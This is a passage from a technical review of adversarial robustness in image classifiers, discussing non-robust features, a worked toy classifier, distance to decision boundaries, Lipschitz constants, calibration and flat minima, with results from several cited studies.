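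Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out bugs. They claim that removing bugs would still leave networks vulnerable, because useful features are fragile too. They also say that networks trained on the next-class set learn more from the perturbations than from the visible object. That was true in their own experiment and, by a small margin, in Nakkiran's ℓ2 experiment, but not in his ℓ∞ one. How much a network prefers fragile features seems to depend on the attack. Even so, 23.7% accuracy on correct labels is well above chance, and a network could not have reached it by learning from the visible objects.

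Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran made images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on this task. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted them all, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels evidently bent its decision boundary close to ordinary images.

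*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit fragile features from attacks that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Removing a bug need not change a network's clean accuracy or its use of fine detail. If much of adversarial training's benefit came from removing bugs, fragile features would explain less of the links between robustness and a network's other properties.

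### A definition that is too broad

Both critics also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For example, a network might add a faint, meaningless pattern to its measure of an animal's furriness. The mixture would still predict the label because it includes furriness, but an attacker could reverse its value by changing the pattern. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real data.

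Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their next-class result rules them out as the explanation. If they were the explanation, the attack would change only the meaningless part of the mixture and leave the fur tied to the wrong label, so a network trained on the altered images would fail on real ones. This is a good reply, because the experiment supports the existence of useful, fragile features better than the definition describes them.

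### Do fragile features help other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ask whether features that help only with supervised classification deserve to be called useful. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by the activation-matching method above. They then trained networks on each version in four ways, one with labels and three without:

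- supervised classification, which uses the labels
- contrastive learning, which matches altered views of the same image
- masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches
- diffusion, which removes added noise

Li and colleagues tested robust and non-robust features under four kinds of training. After each, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from training on the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features on CIFAR-10, and 0.67 and 0.13 on TinyImageNet. With supervised training, however, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.65 on TinyImageNet. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind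 of training.

The way the images were made could produce much of this gap. Each non-robust image still looks like the unrelated photograph it started from, while its label matches only the faint pattern added to it. Training without labels does little to make a network represent the faint pattern instead of the visible object, which gives no information about the label. A low score therefore shows that these methods overlook the pattern, but the pattern may still carry information about the class. An explanation of how supervised classifiers behave requires only that the pattern carries this information.

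Li and colleagues also challenge the robust dataset. Networks trained with labels on their version had 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues found using PGD, so the original robustness was probably not just the result of a weak attack. But accuracy was only about 12% against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, and robustness was close to zero after contrastive learning. Li and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on how the training images are altered. Choosing better training data can make a network somewhat robust, but apparently much less so than adversarial training does.

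### How one change could produce every link

A small example shows how much fragile features could explain. Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and each image has two cues. Cue 1 is a strong, coarse pattern with a value of +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class 90% of the time. Cue 2 is fine detail with a value of +0.05 or −0.05, and its sign matches the class 99% of the time. Within each class, the cues are independent.

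Logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier with a confidence, gives y = +1 the probability

$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When cues are independent within each class, the best classifier adds their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p contributes ln(p/(1 − p)), so cue 1 contributes ln 9 = 2.20 and cue 2 contributes ln 99 = 4.60. The weights are therefore w₁ = 2.20 and w₂ = 4.60/0.05 = 91.9. When the cues disagree, the classifier follows cue 2, so it is right 99% of the time.

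It is also perfectly calibrated. The cues agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892.

| Cues | Share of inputs | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 89.2% | σ(6.79) = 0.999 | 0.891/0.892 = 99.9% |
| Disagree | 10.8% | σ(2.40) = 0.917 | 0.099/0.108 = 91.7% |

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move cue 2 from +0.05 to −0.05 and cue 1 from 1 to 0.9. Even if both cues were right, the score for the correct class becomes 2.20 × 0.9 − 4.60 = −2.62, so the classifier is wrong. It does even worse if either cue was wrong to begin with, so robust accuracy is 0%.

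In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the score for the correct class by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). When ε is 0.1, a positive w₂ adds at most 0.05w₂ to that score, but the attack subtracts 0.1w₂. A negative w₂ doesn't help either, so the best value is exactly zero. The classifier now uses only cue 1, and its accuracy is 90% with or without the attack.

Goh's formula gives the same answer. At this budget (ε = 0.1), the robust usefulness of cue 1 is 0.8 − ε = 0.7, and that of cue 2 is 0.98 − ε/0.05 = −1.02. Training drops cue 2 once the budget reaches 0.049, where its robust usefulness falls to zero.

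The remaining weight, w₁, determines the confidence. Cue 1 is right for 90% of inputs, whose score under attack is (1 − ε)w₁, and wrong for the other 10%, whose score is −(1 + ε)w₁. Setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)}{1+e^{(1-\varepsilon)w_1}} = \frac{0.1\,(1+\varepsilon)}{1+e^{-(1+\varepsilon)w_1}}$$

For ε = 0.1, the solution is w₁ = 2.17, so confidence on clean inputs is σ(2.17) = 0.90, which matches the accuracy. For ε = 0.5, the solution is w₁ = 1.63, and confidence falls to σ(1.63) = 0.84. Accuracy is still 90%, so the classifier is underconfident. As ε approaches 0.8, w₁ shrinks to zero and confidence falls to 0.5.

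If the data shift so that cue 2 becomes random, the standard classifier still follows it and is right only half the time. Its confidence is 0.999 when the cues agree and 0.917 when they disagree. Each case now covers half of the inputs, so its mean confidence is 0.96. The robust classifiers are unaffected. If cue 1 becomes random instead, the robust classifiers fall to 50% accuracy and the standard one stays at 99%.

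| Measure | Standard | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Mean confidence, clean | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Confidence on errors, clean | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Cue 2 random: accuracy / confidence | 50% / 0.96 | 90% / 0.90 | 90% / 0.84 |
| Cue 1 random: accuracy / confidence | 99% / 0.96 | 50% / 0.90 | 50% / 0.84 |

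The example reproduces the lower clean accuracy, the weaker reliance on fine detail and the mixed results on shifted data. It also shows how a robust classifier can be less confident in its errors but worse calibrated, as happens on CIFAR-10.

How much clean accuracy a classifier loses by dropping cue 2 depends on how reliable the cues are. If cue 1 were always right, it would lose none. Ilyas and colleagues give a case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

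They also analysed a model in which features fade gradually. Two classes have normally distributed features with opposite means, and an ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance s. ℓ2 adversarial training with a small budget replaces s with a larger value:

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

The term 1/λ grows with the budget. When 1/λ is 0.1, a feature with variance 1 keeps 84% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 7%. A small budget therefore mainly affects the features with the lowest variance. This may be why Kireev and colleagues got the best accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with much smaller budgets than usual.

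### Corruptions that damage different cues

The example fits the CIFAR-10-C results quite well. Adversarial training helps with noise and blur, which damage fine detail, but hurts on fog, which changes coarse patterns. The example also fits the small effect on ImageNetV2, whose new photographs should leave most cues intact.

This flexibility is also a weakness. If a robust network does better, one can say that the shift damaged faint cues, and if it does worse, that the shift damaged strong ones. The explanation can be tested only if someone measures the damage beforehand. Yin and colleagues did roughly this by measuring how much of each corruption was high-frequency, but frequency is only a proxy for how faint a cue is.

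Real cues may also be less separate than those in the example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features use. If so, a shift would often damage both kinds of feature, and the complete reversal in the table would be rare.

### Why removing fine detail is not enough

A network trained on low-pass images makes little use of fine detail, but PGD still defeats it almost completely. This result is compatible with the explanation because a feature is defined as fragile if it is weak compared with the attack, not if it is high-frequency, and coarse patterns can be weak too.

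The example can include a third cue, a faint coarse pattern with a value of ±0.05 that is right 97% of the time. A low-pass filter removes cue 2 but leaves cues 1 and 3. Cue 3 contributes ln(97/3) = 3.48, more than cue 1's 2.20, so the filtered classifier's prediction always matches cue 3 and is 97% accurate. An attack of 0.1 reverses cue 3, so the score for the correct class is at best 2.20 × 0.9 − 3.48 = −1.50, and robust accuracy is still zero. Adversarial training would have dropped both faint cues.

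*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* offers some support for this. The researchers split attacks into low- and high-frequency parts before adding them to images, and found that attacks on the low-pass network depended heavily on the low-frequency part, so the network evidently had coarse features that a small perturbation could reverse.

### Why backgrounds can gain weight

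Adversarial training favours features that are hard to reverse, whether or not they belong to the object. If cue 1 in the example is the background and cue 2 is the texture of a bird's feathers, the robust classifier uses only the background and fails when the background becomes random. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues, who found that in their linear model ℓ∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only if those features vary more than the core ones.

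In their ℓ2 result, adversarial training uses the spurious feature even if it is no stronger than the core one, because splitting the weight between the two is more robust than relying on either alone. Robustness therefore depends on the whole mixture of features a network uses, and sorting individual features into robust and fragile ones can give the wrong answer.

### The weak point is calibration

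In the example, the robust classifier is underconfident only because adversarial training computes the loss on attacked inputs. The attack raises the loss on wrong answers, so training lowers the weight on cue 1. Dropping cue 2 does not cause the underconfidence, since ordinary training on cue 1 alone would give that cue a weight of ln 9 and the classifier a confidence of 0.90, which is perfectly calibrated. Adversarial training causes both the choice of features and the low confidence, but neither of these causes the other.

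The robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues could be used to test this on real images, because it lets a network learn robust features through ordinary training. If the features cause the underconfidence, networks trained on that dataset should also be underconfident on new images made in the same way. If the adversarial loss causes it, they should be about as well calibrated as other ordinarily trained networks. Normal test images would be a poorer test because they look different from the training images, and that difference alone could affect calibration. Ilyas and colleagues reported these networks' accuracy but not their confidence.

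## Could the distance to the decision boundary be the shared cause?

Another explanation is geometric and doesn't depend on which patterns the network uses. If an image lies far from the decision boundary, an attacker needs a large perturbation to change the answer, and random noise is unlikely to change it. If the class scores also change slowly around the image, the network can't go from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in another over a short distance, so it should be only moderately confident near the boundary. A distant boundary and slowly changing scores might therefore produce robustness, noise tolerance and lower confidence together.

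The link with noise has a precise derivation and good evidence behind it. The link with calibration is much weaker.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to ordinary images, given how often networks misclassify noisy ones. Suppose we add Gaussian noise z, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, to a correctly classified image x₀. Suppose also that the boundary near x₀ is flat, so that the errors fill a half-space, the region beyond a plane at distance d from x₀.

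Let u be the direction from x₀ straight towards the plane, with length 1. The noisy image is an error if the noise moves it at least d in that direction. The movement, u·z, is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values, so it is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is therefore

$$\mu = P(u \cdot z \ge d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

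where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If σ = 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The number of pixel values, n, does not appear in this formula, but the noise typically has a length of about σ√n, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A 1% error rate under random changes of length 39 therefore implies that there is an error about 170 times closer to the image. The noise is long because it spreads over 150,528 directions, but it typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the decision boundary, whereas an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction of the boundary.

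The formula also shows how rare errors under noise must be before a network is robust. For the nearest error to be at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, the error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 has to be about 3 in 10 million.

### How well real networks fit

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one ordinary, one adversarially trained and one trained on noisy images) and two ImageNet networks (one ordinary and one trained on noisy images). For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network made errors 1% of the time, and used PGD to search for the nearest error, at distance d. Most images were close to the predicted line, d = 2.33σ.

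On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise training both increased the distance to the decision boundary and the level of noise the network could tolerate. Adversarial training had the larger effect on distance, and noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the predicted line, with errors further away than predicted. PGD may have missed closer errors, which could explain part of this deviation.

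For one photograph of a panda, the flat-boundary assumption works for one wrong class but may fail for another. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong class, found an error at 0.024. If that class also filled a half-space, noise would produce it 38% of the time. Unless the network made that error about that often, its boundary with that class is not flat.

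A second result needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, for a given error rate, noisy images are furthest from the errors when the errors fill a half-space. For any network with error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). All five networks were already close to this limit, so they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors on them.

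The inequality applies to noisy images, however, and a network can still resist attacks on clean ones in some other way. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network seems to do this by thresholding, which turns nearly black pixels black and nearly white ones white. The network resists small ℓ∞ attacks, but with noise of σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

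Because of this link, measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is also an easy way to check new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only seemed to work because they made gradients vanish, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Which shifts the distance can explain

The derivation helps to explain why adversarial training improves accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images. But it applies only to noise that spreads evenly over all directions, and most shifts don't spread that way. Adversarially trained networks handle fog badly, for example. Ford and colleagues' ordinary network was more accurate than their adversarially trained one by 8 points at the mildest level of fog and 32 at the heaviest. Fog moves an image a long way in particular directions, and the boundary may be close in those directions even if it is further away on average.

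Even tolerance of noise can be narrow. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise directly to images, training an ImageNet network on noise raised its accuracy on them from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the public version of ImageNet-C, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. If noise training had moved the boundary away in every direction, compression that people can hardly see should not have removed most of the benefit.

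The derivation applies even less to a new camera or background. Suppose a new background changes half the values in a 224-by-224 image by 0.3 each. The change has an ℓ2 length of about 82, far beyond any usual attack budget. Whether it alters the model's answer depends on its direction, which the distance to the nearest error does not capture. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that, after adjusting for clean accuracy, resistance to attacks had almost no correlation with accuracy on ImageNetV2.

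### Do gentler slopes make a network robust?

The *local Lipschitz constant* measures how steeply a network's outputs can change near an image. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a given radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes how it limits an attacker. If the network picks class c, no perturbation can change the answer while

$$\|\delta\|_p < \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\mathrm{Lip}(f_c - f_j)}$$

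The numerator is the *margin*, the gap between the winning score and another class's score, and the denominator is the maximum slope, the steepest rate at which that gap can change. A margin of 6 and a maximum slope of 12 guarantee a distance of at least 0.5. A margin of 60 and a maximum slope of 120 guarantee the same distance, so the slope alone doesn't determine robustness.

Yang and colleagues estimated the constant for ten networks on each of two datasets, using a search much like PGD and averaging over test images. Gradient regularisation penalises steep changes in the loss, and locally linear regularisation penalises departures from a straight line. Neither method trains on attacked images in the usual way. Their version of robust self-training used only labelled images.

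| Training | CIFAR-10: constant | Robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 426 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 95 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 39.6% | 452 | 79.2% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.2 | 40.9% | 355 | 79.7% |
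| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 41.8% | 394 | 81.4% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 46.6% | 397 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that smoother networks are mostly more robust. Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between a low Lipschitz constant and high robust accuracy is 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on Restricted ImageNet. Among the last seven networks in the table, it falls to 0.11 and 0.39. Seven networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but most of the overall correlation comes from the difference between these seven and the other three.

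Gradient regularisation shows most clearly that a small local Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gave nearly the same constant as TRADES with β = 1 but half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, its constant was less than half that of TRADES, yet its robust accuracy was 18 points lower. Gradient regularisation may have flattened the scores so much that the margins shrank too.

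More recent comparisons point the same way but involve very few networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant for one conventionally trained and one robustly trained network. The bounds were smaller for the robustly trained network, which also resisted attacks better at all eight attack budgets tested.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) comes closer to a causal test because it deliberately limits the Lipschitz constant. Of two simple CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy, the constrained one withstood larger ℓ2 perturbations, and its accuracy and confidence fell more gradually. Limiting the constant can therefore make a network more robust, at least when the margins don't shrink as fast as the constant does.

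*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a large margin and a very low loss at a point where its local constant is arbitrarily large. A confident prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier's scores change slowly around that point. A large constant also doesn't imply that an error is nearby, because multiplying a linear classifier's scores by a thousand raises its margin and its constant a thousandfold without moving the decision boundary.

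### Can the distance fix calibration?

The distance to the boundary can't determine calibration by itself, because the same rescaling changes confidence without moving the boundary. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, confidence is 0.88. Multiplying the scores by 5 raises it to 0.99995, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.55.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, make this argument for networks with a known limit L on how fast their outputs can change anywhere. If the margin at x is M(x), the guaranteed distance to the boundary under ℓ2 attacks is

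$$R(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Temperature scaling divides M and L by the same number, so R stays the same.

Distance can still limit confidence if L is fixed. An image at distance d from the boundary has a margin of at most √2·L·d. With L = 1 and d = 0.5, the margin is at most 0.71, so with two classes the confidence is at most 0.67. A network this constrained will be underconfident wherever the true answer is clear. With L = 32, the margin can reach 22.6, which hardly limits confidence.

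Chiron and colleagues trained networks under different limits, L, and found that the networks were underconfident when L was low and overconfident when it was high. Calibration was best at about L = 32, but the network trained with L = 1 needed its scores multiplied by only about 1.85. They attribute most of the difference between 32 and 1.85 to that network's much lower accuracy, which makes lower confidence appropriate. Training under another limit therefore changes what the network learns, unlike rescaling its scores afterwards.

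LiST finds a suitable limit automatically. After each pass through the training data, it computes the best temperature T on separate images and replaces the limit L with L/T. For example, if the network is overconfident and T = 1.25, a limit of 40 becomes 32. In one experiment, four different starting limits led to about the same final value.

These results count against distance as the shared cause. Lowering the limit L generally favours robustness over accuracy, so lowering it below its best-calibrated value should make the network more robust but underconfident. Chiron and colleagues also changed the balance between accuracy and robustness without losing calibration. They subtracted a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, which forces the network to learn wider margins, and let L adjust. Robustness and calibration can therefore be adjusted separately, though both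 depend on the slope.

Distance may be more useful for comparing images within one network, since Qin and colleagues generally found the worst overconfidence on images close to the boundary.

### Flat minima in weight space

A related idea concerns changes to the weights instead of the image. Training ends at a *flat minimum* if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The best weights for the training images are not quite the best for the test images, but at a flat minimum this mismatch should raise the test loss only slightly.

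Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, applied the idea to the loss on attacked images. They measured how much random weight changes ν raise it:

$$\text{sharpness} = \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta+\nu,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right] - \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

In each layer, ν can be up to half as long as the layer's weights. The limit is relative because rescaling a network's layers can change simpler measures without changing its predictions. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled the same network in two ways, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives went from 1,990 to 505 in one case and 7,936 in the other. This eigenvalue was not correlated with robustness.

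Across the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness measured with random weight changes had a rank correlation of 0.87 and a linear correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. Sharpness measured with the worst weight change had a linear correlation of 0.54.

Much of this link may come from *robust overfitting*. Late in adversarial training, a network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Stutz and colleagues found that sharpness rises at the same time. The table shows robust error (the share of 1,000 test images misclassified under AutoAttack) after full training and after stopping at the best point. It gives sharpness for the fully trained networks.

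| Adversarial training with | Sharpness | Robust error, full training | Robust error, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 1.21 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Weight clipping | 0.41 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

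The second, third and fourth rows come closest to an intervention on flatness, because these methods tend to find flatter minima. All three lowered robust error after full training. With early stopping, only adversarial weight perturbation beat plain adversarial training, and its one-point lead is too small to be sure of with 1,000 images. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest minimum of the 19 methods compared but ranked tenth for robust error. Flatness may help mainly by preventing overfitting, which early stopping also does. Stutz and colleagues show that early stopping also finds flatter minima, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

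The high correlation may also partly reflect confidence. With ten classes, a uniform guess has a loss of 2.3. Stutz and colleagues found that above that level, lowering the loss mostly makes wrong answers less confident and barely changes the number of errors. Scaling up all of a network's scores by the same factor would raise both its sharpness and its loss on confident errors, but leave its robust error the same. Label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, nearly halved sharpness but lowered robust error by only 1.6 points after full training.

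These networks all had adversarial training, so the correlation doesn't explain how they differ from ordinary ones. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a more general theoretical link between flatness under changes to the image and flatness under changes to the weights. The basic reason is easy to see in a network's first layer, which multiplies the image x by a matrix of weights W:

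$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

Perturbing an image has the same effect as a particular change to the weights, but that change depends on the image. An actual change to the weights affects every image at once, so flatness under random weight changes doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks. Flatness may not even be necessary for ordinary generalisation, as *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

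### Do frequency preferences follow from separable classes?

Researchers can also measure distance inside a network. Each image produces a pattern of activity in a layer. The patterns from all the views of one object, such as a dog from different angles and in different light, form a continuous surface called an *object manifold*. A simple final layer can tell objects apart if their manifolds are compact and a flat boundary fits between them.

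In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao and colleagues propose that this separation, rather than a preference for certain frequencies, makes brain-guided networks robust. A network that learns to separate objects should favour features that differ between objects but stay stable when the view changes. Coarse shape fits this description more often than fine texture does, so a low-frequency preference could emerge without contributing much to robustness. This would explain why steering networks towards low frequencies improved robustness so little.

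The main support comes from earlier work that Shao and colleagues cite. Brain-guided networks had more compact categories that were easier to separate with a flat boundary. Training networks to copy only the coarse geometry of human brain responses also qualitatively reproduced the robustness gains, which is better evidence of a cause than the first finding.

Shao and colleagues' own measurement is less direct. They computed the distance between the brain responses to each pair of images in a set, did the same for each network's activity, and correlated the two sets of distances. They used three brain regions, from early to late in visual processing. Most of the frequency-steered networks were no more similar to the brain than an ordinary network. Strong steering with the mixture of blurs modestly increased similarity to the early and middle regions, but by far less than brain guidance did.

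A frequency preference therefore doesn't produce brain-like geometry, which fits the proposal but doesn't test whether the geometry produces the preference. Resemblance to the brain is also not the same as separability. Well-separated classes inside a network protect it only if small changes to the pixels cause small movements in the layer where the classes separate, so any explanation based on separability also needs this condition to hold. If two classes are 10 units apart and a perturbation within the attack budget can move an image by 20, the separation doesn't protect the network.
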